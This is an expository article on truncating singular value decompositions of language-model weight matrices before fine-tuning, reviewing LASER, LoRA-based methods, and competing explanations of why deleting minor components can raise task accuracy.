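# Truncating the singular value decomposition of pretrained weights before fine-tuning

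## Weight matrices, singular values and what truncation removes

Singular value truncation edits a trained neural network by deleting parts of its weight matrices, the large tables of numbers that store what the network has learned. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size, and truncation keeps the large pieces and deletes the small ones. Engineers have long used truncation to compress networks, and some researchers now use it to improve them. Several methods for adapting language models begin by truncating the weights, on the view that the smallest pieces contain noise or knowledge not needed for the new task.

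Language models are usually trained in stages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define pretraining as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens (words or pieces of words) in vast amounts of text. Truncation takes place after pretraining and before fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as answering medical questions.

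### What the matrices do to a vector

Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each token in its input, and passes these vectors through a stack of a dozen to about a hundred blocks. In an earlier draft of their textbook's transformer chapter, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the vector as a stream. Each part of a block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back.

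One part of the block, attention, brings in information from other tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the value vectors. An output matrix turns the sum back into a vector of length *d*. The other part, the feed-forward network or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Its input matrix expands the vector, from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each number, for instance by setting negative ones to zero, and its output matrix brings the vector back to length *d*.

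That makes six matrices per block in the basic design. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), which led to much of the recent interest in truncation, mainly targets these matrices. Outside the blocks, the embedding turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding turns the final vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Every weight matrix W maps an input vector x to Wx, in which each number is a weighted sum of the numbers in x.

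### The decomposition, rank and energy

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the singular value decomposition is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₚuₚvₚᵀ, where p is the smaller of m and n.

The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. The vectors vᵢ are input directions and the vectors uᵢ are output directions. Within each set, the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Each term of the sum is a singular component, which multiplies the amount of x along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. Deleting one component leaves the contribution of every other component to Wx unchanged.

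The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Truncation to rank k keeps the k principal components, those with the largest singular values, and deletes the rest, the minor components. Sharma and colleagues call the minor components "higher-order" and report the fraction of the rank they keep, so a setting of 0.01 removes 99% of the components.

Pretrained weight matrices have no obvious rank at which to truncate them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) note in *LoRA* that weight matrices typically have full rank, so truncation discards nonzero singular values. *SMoA* (2026), drawing on earlier measurements of transformer weights, describes a long tail of singular values, with no sudden drop from a few large values to many near zero.

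The usual measure of how much truncation removes is the energy share, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the deleted components divided by the sum of all squared singular values in the matrix. The latter sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of W. *CERSA* (Ge, Geng and colleagues, 2026) fixes the share to keep, typically 90 to 95%, and retains as many components of each matrix as that requires. In ViT-Large, an image model, the discarded 5 to 10% of the energy takes up between 50 and 90% of the dimensions. *VeFA* (2025) reports that roughly the top two-thirds of the components hold more than 99% of the energy in two language models, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Medium, and in the image-text model CLIP. It treats the remaining components as close to numerical noise and unlikely to encode anything stable or meaningful.

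The energy figure alone cannot support that conclusion, because squaring makes small singular values look smaller relative to large ones. If a third of the components share 1% of the energy, their typical singular value can still be about a sixth of the typical value for the whole matrix, far above rounding error. Whether such components matter depends on the inputs they receive in the model.

### What the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem promises

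The case for deleting the smallest singular values rests on the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. By this theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to W than the truncated matrix Wₖ, whether the error W − Wₖ is measured by the Frobenius norm or the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the squared error in this norm equals the sum of the squared singular values that were deleted. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and the error in this norm equals the largest deleted singular value, σₖ₊₁.

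Both are errors in the weights. The spectral error also bounds the change in a layer's output, which cannot exceed σₖ₊₁ times the length of the input. But this bound can be large compared with the output itself, even for a matrix with two components.

The matrix W = diag(3, 0.5) multiplies the first number of its input by 3 and the second by 0.5. Its singular values are 3 and 0.5, and its energy, the sum of their squares, is 9.25. Deleting the smaller component removes 0.25/9.25, or 2.7%, of the energy, so a rule that keeps 95% would delete it. For the input (0.1, 2), the full matrix returns (0.3, 1.0), a vector of length 1.044, while the truncated matrix returns (0.3, 0). The error has length 1.0, which is 96% of the length of the original output. For the input (2, 0.1), the same truncation causes an error of less than 1%.

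The theorem holds in both cases, but it does not account for which inputs occur. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) calls truncated decomposition "agnostic to the neural network's actual function" because small weights can matter a great deal when they multiply large inputs. To correct for this, the paper describes running representative data through the layer, estimating how its inputs vary, and scaling the weight matrix accordingly before decomposing it, a step known as whitening. Suppose the two inputs to diag(3, 0.5) average zero, are uncorrelated, and have typical sizes of 0.1 and 2. The scaled matrix is then diag(0.3, 1.0), which reverses the order of the components. Truncating to rank one now deletes the component whose raw singular value was 3, and the typical output error is 0.3, compared with 1.0 without whitening. *DipSVD* (2025)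 derives the general rule that, after whitening, deleting one component causes an output error equal to its singular value, and deleting several causes an error equal to the square root of the sum of their squared singular values.

Truncation that changes the output only slightly can still harm predictions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, truncated the unembedding of ten open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and compared each cut with the removal of random subspaces of the same rank. Removing the components with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random removal did in almost every model, but it raised the loss more in every model, whether Xu removed 5, 10 or 20% of the rank. If "cup" and "glass" are both likely next words, the prediction depends on the small difference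 between their scores, and the smallest components carry a large share of such differences. Shifts spread over thousands of implausible words add up to a larger change in the logits but hardly affect the prediction. The importance of a component therefore can't be read directly from the size of its singular value. Xu's experiment covers only the unembedding, with no retraining afterwards, so it does not settle what happens inside the blocks, where most truncation methods operate.

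### Fine-tuning, LoRA and perplexity

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. That takes a lot of memory, because the training procedure stores several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced, avoids most of this cost. It freezes the pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

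W + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a scaling constant. The number r is the adapter rank. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, the adapter holds r(m + n) trainable numbers against mn in the full matrix. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and an adapter rank of 8, that is 65,536 against 16.8 million.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found, in experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. It also matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even with an adapter of rank 1. LoRA falls behind when the dataset exceeds what the adapter can store, or when the adapter covers only the attention matrices. A gain over a poorly configured LoRA run is therefore weak evidence for any new method, including truncation.

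Ordinary LoRA initializes B to zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model, but if the frozen matrix is the truncated Wₖ, training starts from a model that already behaves differently. Training can also undo some of the truncation. An adapter of rank r can restore up to r deleted components if doing so helps fit the training data, though this isn't guaranteed.

The standard check on general language ability is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, where lower is better. An average loss of about 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, the same uncertainty as an even choice among five tokens. Because perplexity averages over all the text, most of it ordinary, a model can lose long-tail knowledge (facts that appear rarely in the training data) with little change in perplexity. Accuracy can also improve while perplexity worsens. When Sharma and colleagues truncated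 MLP matrices in the 2021 model GPT-J, accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 13.3% to 24.1%, while perplexity worsened slightly, from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

### Deleting to improve and deleting to shrink

Truncation can be used to compress a model or to improve it, and the two goals need different evidence. Compression accepts some damage in exchange for a smaller file or faster computation, so the fair comparison is with another model of the same size. If the goal is improvement, the truncated model has to beat the original. Removing 90% of the components with little loss in performance supports using truncation for compression, but it does not show that those components were noise. They may have duplicated what other parts of the model do, or served inputs that the benchmark leaves out.

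Truncation also saves no memory by itself. Multiplying the surviving components back together gives another m × n matrix, which takes as much memory and computation as W. Storing the factors separately takes k(m + n) numbers, which for a square matrix saves space only when k is below half the full rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, deleting 5% of the components and storing the rest as factors would take about 31.9 million numbers, nearly twice the original 16.8 million. Some fine-tuning methods remove only a small share of the components, so better results have to justify the truncation. Ge and colleagues aim to save memory, so they remove many components and store the factors separately. On ViT-Large, retaining 90% of the energy brought memory use in fine-tuning below the size of the original weights and lowered average accuracy on three image datasets by about 0.3%.

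### Three claims inside the noise reading

The noise reading is that minor components carry noise or irrelevant knowledge, so deleting them should help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MiLoRA*, write that these components contain "noisy or long-tail information" and credit Sharma and colleagues with the observation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *KaSA*, use nearly the same words and delete a few minor components before fine-tuning. Ge and colleagues describe what they discard as insignificant features and noise.

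The phrase "noisy or long-tail" covers both noise, which can be removed without loss, and rare facts, which a user may ask for. The premise also doesn't determine what to do with the minor components. MiLoRA keeps and trains them, because new learning will disturb the matrix least there, while KaSA discards them. All of these methods rank components by the singular values of the raw weights, without adjusting for the inputs, and that ranking failed for diag(3, 0.5).

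Three separate claims are at work here, and each needs its own comparison:

1. Deleting minor components does no harm. The test sets the truncated model against the original, with no training in between, on perplexity and on rare facts as well as on common benchmarks.
2. Deleting them helps by itself. Here the truncated model has to beat the original, again with no training.
3. Deleting them helps the fine-tuning that follows. The test fine-tunes the truncated model and the original in the same way, on the same data, and compares the results.

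Cutting small singular values can be harmless without being useful, and it can also hurt at first but still leave a better starting point for training. The timing of the cut also matters. In experiments on BERT, an older language model, *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that deleting small singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on final accuracy, while deleting the same ones after fine-tuning degraded it severely. The result from before fine-tuning is evidence that the cut did little damage on that task. It is not evidence that the cut helped, although it is sometimes taken as support for the view that small singular values are noise.

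## Choosing which matrices to cut: rank reduction without retraining

The claim that deleting minor components helps without further training rests mainly on one method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). Sharma and colleagues posted it in December 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Compression methods usually truncate every matrix by the same amount, and accuracy holds steady or falls. LASER truncates a single matrix, often very severely, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This often raises accuracy on a given task if one picks the right matrix, so most of the method is a search for it.

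### How the search works

A cut is defined by the type of matrix, its layer, and the fraction of its maximum rank to keep. An MLP input matrix in GPT-J has 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns, so a fraction of 0.01 keeps 40 of its 4,096 singular components.

To choose the settings for a task, Sharma and colleagues use 20% of its labelled examples. For each combination of settings, they truncate one matrix, measure the model's accuracy on those examples, and restore the matrix. They then report how the most accurate combination performs on the other 80%. Those examples played no part in the choice, so picking the best of hundreds of cuts does not inflate the reported score.

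The search is simple but slow. The published grid covers both MLP matrices in every layer at seven fractions, from 0.9 down to 0.01. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, that makes 2 × 28 × 7 = 392 truncated models to test. The real grid was probably larger, since several of the best settings keep a fraction of 0.4, which is not among the seven. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) counts nine fractions, or 504 models. The largest task is CounterFact, a set of facts for the model to complete, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Testing all 504 models on 20% of its data, or 13,151 examples, takes about 6.6 million forward passes (runs of the model on one input). Adding the four attention matrices would triple that.

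Cuts can also be combined. With seven fractions plus the option of no cut, the 56 MLP matrices of GPT-J allow 8⁵⁶ different models, roughly 4 × 10⁵⁰, which is too many to try. Sharma and colleagues instead search greedily, accepting one cut at a time. They start with the last layer and the most severe cut, then work towards earlier layers and milder cuts. They don't report how many evaluations this takes. If they make one pass through the grid and test each candidate on top of the cuts already accepted, they need at most 392, the same as for a single cut. Searching the whole grid again after every accepted cut would take about 2,000 evaluations for five cuts.

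On CounterFact, the greedy search reached 29.2%, against 24.0% for the best single cut. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper labels the 29.2% as top-10 accuracy, while the 24.0% is ordinary accuracy. Top-10 accuracy counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's ten most likely tokens, so if the label is right, the reported 5.2-point difference compares two different measures.

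### Where cuts help

Before settling on the MLP matrices, Sharma and colleagues truncated every type of matrix in GPT-J, layer by layer, and measured the loss on CounterFact. Removing most of an attention matrix barely changed the loss. Truncating the MLP matrices raised the loss in early layers but lowered it from around layer 20 onward, most clearly for the input matrix.

Sreeram and colleagues, including Sharma, later checked the decision to leave attention out. Their best cut to an MLP input matrix raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact from 13.1% to 23.2%. Their best cuts to MLP output, key and query matrices left it between 13.0% and 13.3%.

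A well-chosen matrix can be cut very far. As Sharma and colleagues deleted more components, the set of questions that GPT-J answered correctly only grew. Its top-10 accuracy dipped at a reduction of 99.95%, when about two of the 4,096 components remained. Removing the layer did worse than truncating the matrix, but could still do better than leaving the matrix whole.

The gain does not depend on the singular value decomposition either. Setting the individual weights with the smallest absolute values in the late MLP layers to zero raised accuracy on CounterFact in a similar way. This counts against any explanation of the gain that relies specifically on singular components.

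The table gives the percentage accuracy Sharma and colleagues report before and after the best single cut, then the matrix cut, its layer and the share of its rank kept. Layer numbers start at zero, so the last layer is 27 in GPT-J and 31 in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

| Task | GPT-J | Cut in GPT-J | Llama 2 | Cut in Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (completing facts) | 13.1 → 24.0 | input, 27, 1% | 35.6 → 37.6 | input, 28, 5% |
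| WikidataQA (completing facts) | 51.8 → 65.9 | input, 27, 1% | 59.5 → 62.0 | input, 27, 1% |
| HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 19.6 → 19.5 | input, 27, 10% | 16.5 → 17.2 | input, 27, 20% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2 → 56.2 | input, 24, 1% | 59.3 → 64.5 | input, 30, 20% |
| TruthfulQA (true or false answers) | 54.9 → 55.6 | input, 7, 80% | 50.5 → 56.2 | input, 30, 5% |
| Bios Gender (gender from a biography) | 70.9 → 97.5 | input, 14, 1% | 75.5 → 88.4 | input, 24, 1% |
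| Bios Profession (job from a biography) | 75.6 → 82.1 | input, 18, 1% | 85.0 → 86.7 | output, 30, 40% |
| Epistemic reasoning (who believes what) | 37.1 → 38.3 | input, 26, 1% | 44.8 → 63.4 | output, 28, 1% |

In Llama 2, all of these cuts are in the last quarter of the layers, while in GPT-J they range from layer 7 to layer 27. RoBERTa, a much smaller model with 12 layers, does not fit the pattern. Five of its eight best cuts are in the first four layers, and seven keep at least 40% of the rank. The late MLP layers are therefore a reasonable place to start cutting in a larger model, but the search is still necessary.

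Moving a cut by a single layer can change accuracy substantially. In *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) kept 1% of the rank of an MLP input matrix in GPT-J. The model scored 24.0% on CounterFact with the cut at layer 27, but 17.3% with the same cut at layer 26. For FEVER, their search chose layer 10 and the original search chose layer 24. The model scored about two points higher with their choice.

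### What the accuracy gains mean

Including RoBERTa, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task, by between 0.6 and 26.6 percentage points. GPT-J's accuracy fell by 0.1 points on HotPotQA, and RoBERTa's did not change on TruthfulQA. For GPT-J on CounterFact, the text of the ICLR paper reports a rise from 13.3% to 24.1%, while its results table reports 13.1% to 24.0%. Answers also became more consistent. CounterFact has three phrasings of each question, and among the questions GPT-J already answered correctly, the share it got right in every phrasing rose by about 24.8 percentage points.

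The loss got worse, though, in six of the 22 cases where accuracy improved. These include the largest accuracy gain, GPT-J's on Bios Gender, where the loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20. This can happen because accuracy only requires the model to give the correct one of "male" and "female" a higher probability than the other, while the loss depends on the correct word's probability among all possible words. Here that probability fell from about 2.1% to 1.5% on average (a geometric mean).

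Scoring rules matter on CounterFact too. GPT-J had to give the answer as its first token, while Llama 2 could generate up to ten tokens. On the questions that GPT-J got right only after the cut, it had often begun with a word such as "the", which would have counted as wrong even if the correct name came next. Some of its 10.9-point gain may therefore come from a change of format, and Llama 2 gained only 2.0 points. Sreeram and colleagues argue more generally that LASER mostly adapts a model to the style of the prompts. Format can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-J also had ten tokens on WikidataQA and still gained 14.1 points. Sharma and colleagues think that the cut uncovers facts that are rare in the training data.

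The results on epistemic reasoning deserve more suspicion. The task is to label whether one statement about people's beliefs follows from another, as either entailment or non-entailment. GPT-J and RoBERTa are very different models, yet both score exactly 37.1% before any cuts. GPT-J stayed at 37.1% when Sreeram and colleagues tried cuts that did not help, and their best cut raised it to 62.9%, so the two scores add up to 100%.

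Most likely, the model gives the same answer to every question, and the cut makes it switch to the other answer. If so, always choosing the more common label would score 62.9%, and Llama 2, which rises from 44.8% to 63.4%, ends only half a point above that. There is a similar coincidence on TruthfulQA, where Llama 2 rises to 56.2%, RoBERTa's score both before and after its own cut. The published accuracy tables have no row for a constant answer. One would be worth adding in any repeat of these experiments, since it takes almost no computation.

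Bios Gender is more convincing because a constant answer is very unlikely to explain a score of 97.5%. CounterFact and WikidataQA have open-ended answers, so the objection does not apply to them.

### The cost to ordinary text

Sharma and colleagues measured GPT-J's perplexity on held-out text from the Pile, the collection on which the model was trained. Truncating an MLP input matrix raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0, and truncating an MLP output matrix raised it by 0.1. The larger increase corresponds to about 0.04 more loss per token, which is small, but it comes from truncating only one of the model's 168 attention and MLP matrices. The deleted components were evidently of some use on ordinary text, even where deleting them helped with a particular task. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens its probabilities, might repair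 the damage, but they did not test this.

### Faster searches

Two later groups tried to avoid testing every matrix. Sreeram and colleagues use gradients, which describe how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights. If G is the gradient of the loss L with respect to a matrix W, the gradient for one singular value is

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ.

They compute this for the 20 smallest singular values of each matrix, add up the negative results, and shortlist the matrices with the most negative totals. A hundred examples are enough to produce the same top five matrices as the full 20% of the data.

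Their reason for the rule is hard to follow. They take a negative gradient as a sign that the component should be removed, but by the usual convention it means that increasing σᵢ would lower the loss, which is a reason to keep the component. Unless their code reverses the sign, the rule may just be finding matrices the task is sensitive to.

Testing only the five shortlisted matrices took about a tenth of the computation of the full search, and on six of the eight tasks GPT-J's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the full search's. On Bios Gender, the shortlist did not include the best matrix, and accuracy was 81.0% instead of 97.5%.

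Sreeram and colleagues also tried choosing the cut using just 100 labelled examples. When accuracy is near 50%, a sample that small has a standard error of about five points, as large as many of the gains. On FEVER, the cut chosen from a full sweep scored on 100 examples reached 50.4%, barely better than the original model, while the cut chosen using the usual 20% of the data reached 56.2%.

Huang and colleagues shortlist matrices without computing gradients. For each of a matrix's smallest components, usually 50 in GPT-J, they compare the outputs for different tokens of an input. A component's outputs all lie along one direction uᵢ, so any two point either the same way or opposite ways. Huang and colleagues average the cosine of the angle between outputs over all pairs of tokens. The average is low when the output's sign often changes between tokens. If it is lower than the same average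 for the layer's whole output, the component becomes a candidate for deletion. Huang and colleagues then run the usual test with labelled data on the ten matrices with the most scattered small components. They chose the number ten by comparing final test accuracies, so the test data had some influence on the method.

On GPT-J, LASER gains 8.2 points on average over the eight tasks. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 11.3 points with 37 times less computation. Sreeram and colleagues report 9.2 with 52 times less, using a version that also splits the matrix into blocks of rows and truncates each block separately. But the whole advantage over LASER comes from epistemic reasoning, where LASER's search found almost no gain and both newer searches found the jump to about 62%. Without that task, the average gain is 9.2 points for LASER, 9.2 for Huang and colleagues, and 6.9 for Sreeram and colleagues.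 The forward-only method therefore seems to save computation at equal quality, while the fastest gradient method loses about a quarter of the gain.

### Replications and a tensor version

Huang and colleagues reran the original search on RoBERTa, and their results were within one percentage point of the published ones on seven of the eight tasks. The exception was again epistemic reasoning, where Sharma and colleagues had reported a rise from 37.1% to 41.8%, but the rerun reached only 37.3%.

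They also applied LASER to six open models that the original paper had not covered:

| Model | Before | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V1 7B Chat | 55.1 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 51.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.3 | 60.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 48.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2 57B-A14B Instruct | 39.9 | 62.1 |

Every model gains 6 to 22 points, but all six end up below the 62.9% that a constant answer would probably score on this epistemic reasoning task. The table is therefore poor evidence that the cut improves a model's reasoning. It does show that the search can still find a cut that changes how a newer model answers this task, although only Gemma 4 dates from 2026 and the others are from 2023 and 2024. Better evidence of improved reasoning would require running the same models on tasks such as CounterFact or Bios Gender.

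Elichi and Jbilou (2026), in *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models*, changed the decomposition instead of the search. Their variant, TLASER, divides an MLP matrix into four square blocks and stacks them into a three-dimensional array. It then applies a cosine transform across the blocks, truncates each transformed block, and reverses the transform. This is meant to exploit similarities between blocks, which an ordinary decomposition does not use.

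Elichi and Jbilou tested TLASER on layer 27 of GPT-J with 500 TruthfulQA examples, keeping 70% of the rank. Cutting one MLP matrix gave 56.4% accuracy with TLASER and 56.0% with LASER, a difference of two questions. When they cut both MLP matrices, LASER led by two questions. They call these results directional trends and do not claim statistical significance. TLASER also reproduced the original weights about 2.5 times more accurately, but a smaller error is expected because it keeps about 1.6 times as many numbers at the same rank setting.

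### What the method requires of a user

The best cut differs between tasks, so a user must repeat the search for each one, using labelled examples. Rules such as the fixed energy share of Ge and colleagues need no labels, but they are not designed to find cuts that raise accuracy. There is also no theory to guide the choice. Sharma, Ash and Misra's project page, *LASER*, reports a quick gain of 5 to 6 points on CounterFact for another model, Phi-1.5, but warns that improvement is not mathematically guaranteed.

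The labels also make the main comparison less fair than it looks. LASER uses thousands of labelled examples to choose a cut, while the original model is tested with a bare prompt and no labelled examples. The same examples could be used to fine-tune the model, to put worked examples in the prompt, or, on a task with two labels, to correct a bias towards one of them. Beating the original model shows that truncation can help, but anyone deciding whether to use LASER also needs to know how it compares with these other uses of the labels.

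Sharma and colleagues did no fine-tuning after the cut, so their results don't show whether truncation makes a better starting point for training. Huang and colleagues tested this on a small scale with RoBERTa on Bios Gender. They fine-tuned the matrix their search had selected, once from its truncated form and once from its original form. The truncated start did better, especially in the early rounds of training. The early lead is unsurprising because truncation alone had already raised accuracy from 87.5% to 93.4%. The more useful result may be that the search also found a good matrix to train. Training only the selected matrix, 1.89% of the model's parameters, reached 95.1%, compared with 95.6% for training the MLP input matrices of all twelve layers and 89.3% for training only the matrix the search ranked worst.

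## What the removed components were doing

Deleting components adds no information to a model. If a truncated model correctly answers a question that the full model got wrong, the remaining weights must already have been able to produce the answer, and something in the deleted components must have interfered. Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of this interference in two analyses of GPT-J on CounterFact, where their best single truncation nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

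### Rare facts gained most

GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, so Sharma and colleagues could estimate how often each fact appeared in it. They retrieved every text that mentions both the fact's subject and its answer, such as "Danielle Darrieux" and "French", and grouped the facts by the number of matches. Truncation raised top-10 accuracy most for the facts with the fewest matches. The questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation were also mostly about such facts.

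The count is rough, since a text can mention both Darrieux and French without stating that French was her mother tongue. Common facts also probably had less room to improve, because the full model already answered more of them correctly. The pattern therefore shows which facts improved after the cut, but not that the deleted components were specifically related to rare facts.

### The minor components on their own

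In the second analysis, Sharma and colleagues did the reverse, keeping only the minor components of the matrix, and looked at the questions that the model had answered correctly only after ordinary truncation. The full model had usually answered these with a common word such as "the". With only the minor components, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as naming the wrong language. As they added larger components back, the output shifted towards common words and became less similar, on average, to the true answer.

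They hypothesize that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, and that this conflict leads the model to output a generic word when all the components are present. On this account, deleting the minor components removes the wrong answers, so the model can output the right one. They describe the evidence that minor components hold wrong answers of the right type as anecdotal.

The experiment also needs a baseline that measures the model's answers to the same questions with the whole matrix set to zero. The rest of GPT-J still runs without the principal components, and its earlier blocks may already represent that the answer should be a language. If the model gives the same wrong languages with the matrix zeroed, they don't come from the minor components.

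### A task where a common word competes with the answer

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer a different explanation, in which the model has learned to predict the common word. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a natural continuation whatever came before. They call this a distributional association because the prediction needs only the last token. Predicting "Mary" because an earlier sentence mentioned her is what they call in-context reasoning, which requires information from several tokens.

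To study the two together, they built an artificial task with 65 ordinary characters and one noise token. One of the characters is the trigger. Each sequence has its own randomly drawn target. The token after each trigger is the target with probability 1 − α and the noise token with probability α. The other characters follow one another as they do in a sample of Shakespeare. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token.

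Suppose the trigger is "k", the noise token is "#" and the target is "e". The text then contains both "ke" and "k#", and the model has to look back to find the "e". In the next sequence the target might be "m", but the noise token is still "#".

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on this task with α set to 0.5. The full model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5. When they deleted the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98. Deleting the first instead made the model predict noise most of the time. But when the second feed-forward layer was purely linear, deleting the first worked better.

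The full model's probability of 0.5 was correct, because half of the triggers in its training data precede the noise token. The truncated model looks better because the test data contain no noise. On data like the training data, truncation would raise the average loss on the final token from about 0.69 to roughly 2 or more. LASER similarly improved GPT-J's accuracy on chosen questions but slightly worsened its perplexity on ordinary text.

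### Why the feed-forward layer learns the common word

The model learned to predict the noise token within about five training steps and only later learned to find the target. Chen and colleagues explain this order using a simpler network with one linear feed-forward layer, one attention layer and weights that start at zero.

The feed-forward layer sees only the last token, which is always the trigger. With α at 0.5, half of the training examples push its output towards the same noise token, while the other half pull towards 65 different targets. The first training step raises the noise token's score by about 0.48 times the learning rate and changes every other score by less than 0.01 times the learning rate. Attention starts out by averaging over the whole sequence, so its signal is much weaker. For learning rate η and N ordinary tokens, the first step gives the noise token a lead of about

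- ηα through the feed-forward layer, and
- ηα/N through attention.

The number of examples needed to detect the noise reliably also grows in proportion to N for attention, but only with the logarithm of N for the feed-forward layer.

Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise, attention can specialize. Chen and colleagues prove that attention's next training step favors positions just after a trigger and, among those, favors targets over noise tokens. The trained two-layer model behaved the same way. But the proof covers a single step with unlimited data, and a related argument in their appendix relies on the noise token being rarer than ordinary tokens. They note that the argument's result would reverse if it were more common. "The" is among the most common words in English, so the theory does not apply directly to real text.

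### When the noise sits in a minor component

Deleting a whole layer is a cruder operation than truncating a matrix. To explain truncation, Chen and colleagues study a single matrix that has to store both the right answers and the noise. In the case they prove, there are two inputs, each with its own correct output, and a noise output that follows either input with probability α, between 0.2 and 0.4. Training gives the matrix the form

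W = β₁(1, −1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1) + β₂(1, 1, −2)ᵀ(1, 1),

where the third output is the noise. The β₁ component tells the two inputs apart. The β₂ component treats them alike and only adjusts the noise score relative to the other two. As training continues, β₁ keeps growing and β₂ tends towards −β₁/3, which makes the singular values about 2β₁ and 1.15β₁. Truncation to rank one therefore deletes the noise component. The full matrix goes on predicting noise with probability α, while for the truncated matrix that probability shrinks towards zero.

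The noise component is the smaller of the two, but with these singular values it holds 25% of the matrix's energy, so a rule that retains 90 or 95% of the energy would keep it. With more inputs, the noise still occupies one component, but Chen and colleagues found that α determines whether that component is the smallest. If it isn't, ordinary truncation removes useful components before the noise.

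In a two-layer transformer trained without feed-forward layers, attention had to store everything. Truncating one of the attention matrices to 5% of its rank improved predictions slightly, but truncating it to 1% ruined them.

### Common words in real models

Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. Within about ten training steps, "the" became one of the top predictions after a preposition. The models could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" with the right name until around step 2,000, and truncation began to help at about the same point.

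The table gives the probabilities of the next word after "Madrid is located in" for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The last column is calculated by lowering "the" and "a" to their probabilities after truncation and dividing the remaining probability among the other words in their original proportions.

| Next word | Full model | Truncated model | Only "the" and "a" lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
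| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | 0.178 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

"Spain" was already in second place, and lowering the two common words would be enough to put it first. Lowering them also accounts for most of the change in "southern" and "northern", but not for all of the rise in "Spain", so truncation also raised the correct answer in some more specific way.

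The full model already contained the answer. When allowed to continue, it wrote that Madrid is located in "the north of Spain", which is the wrong region but the right country. Chen and colleagues also point out that the full model completes the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of" with "Spain".

Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, suggest that a better prompt can replace truncation. They truncated an MLP output matrix in Phi-3, Llama 3.1 8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Truncation improved all three models' scores when the prompt contained one or two worked examples, but lowered them when it contained four or eight. The largest gain was Phi-3's with one example, from 56.0% to 66.1%, and the other gains were between 0.7 and 2.2 points. Each model scored highest without truncation, with more examples in the prompt.

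### Clashing answers or a learned common word

Both explanations can account for a common word that disappears after truncation. Suppose the principal components give French a score of 4, German 0 and "the" 3, while the minor components give French 0, German 4 and "the" 3. The totals are 4, 4 and 6, so "the" has the highest total even though it is second in each part. Deleting the minor components leaves French with the highest score.

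The result is the same if the minor components give German a score of zero. French loses because of the extra 3 points for "the", so the clash between languages does no work in this example. (In a real model the scores add up only approximately, especially when the cut is to an MLP input matrix, because a nonlinear function comes afterwards.)

A learned preference for common words can also explain why rare facts gained most. If the correct answer scores 8 for a common fact and 4 for a rare one, and "the" scores 6 in both cases, the model gets only the rare fact wrong. Lowering the score for "the" to 3 corrects the rare fact and leaves the answer for the common one unchanged. This can happen even if the minor components contain nothing about rare facts.

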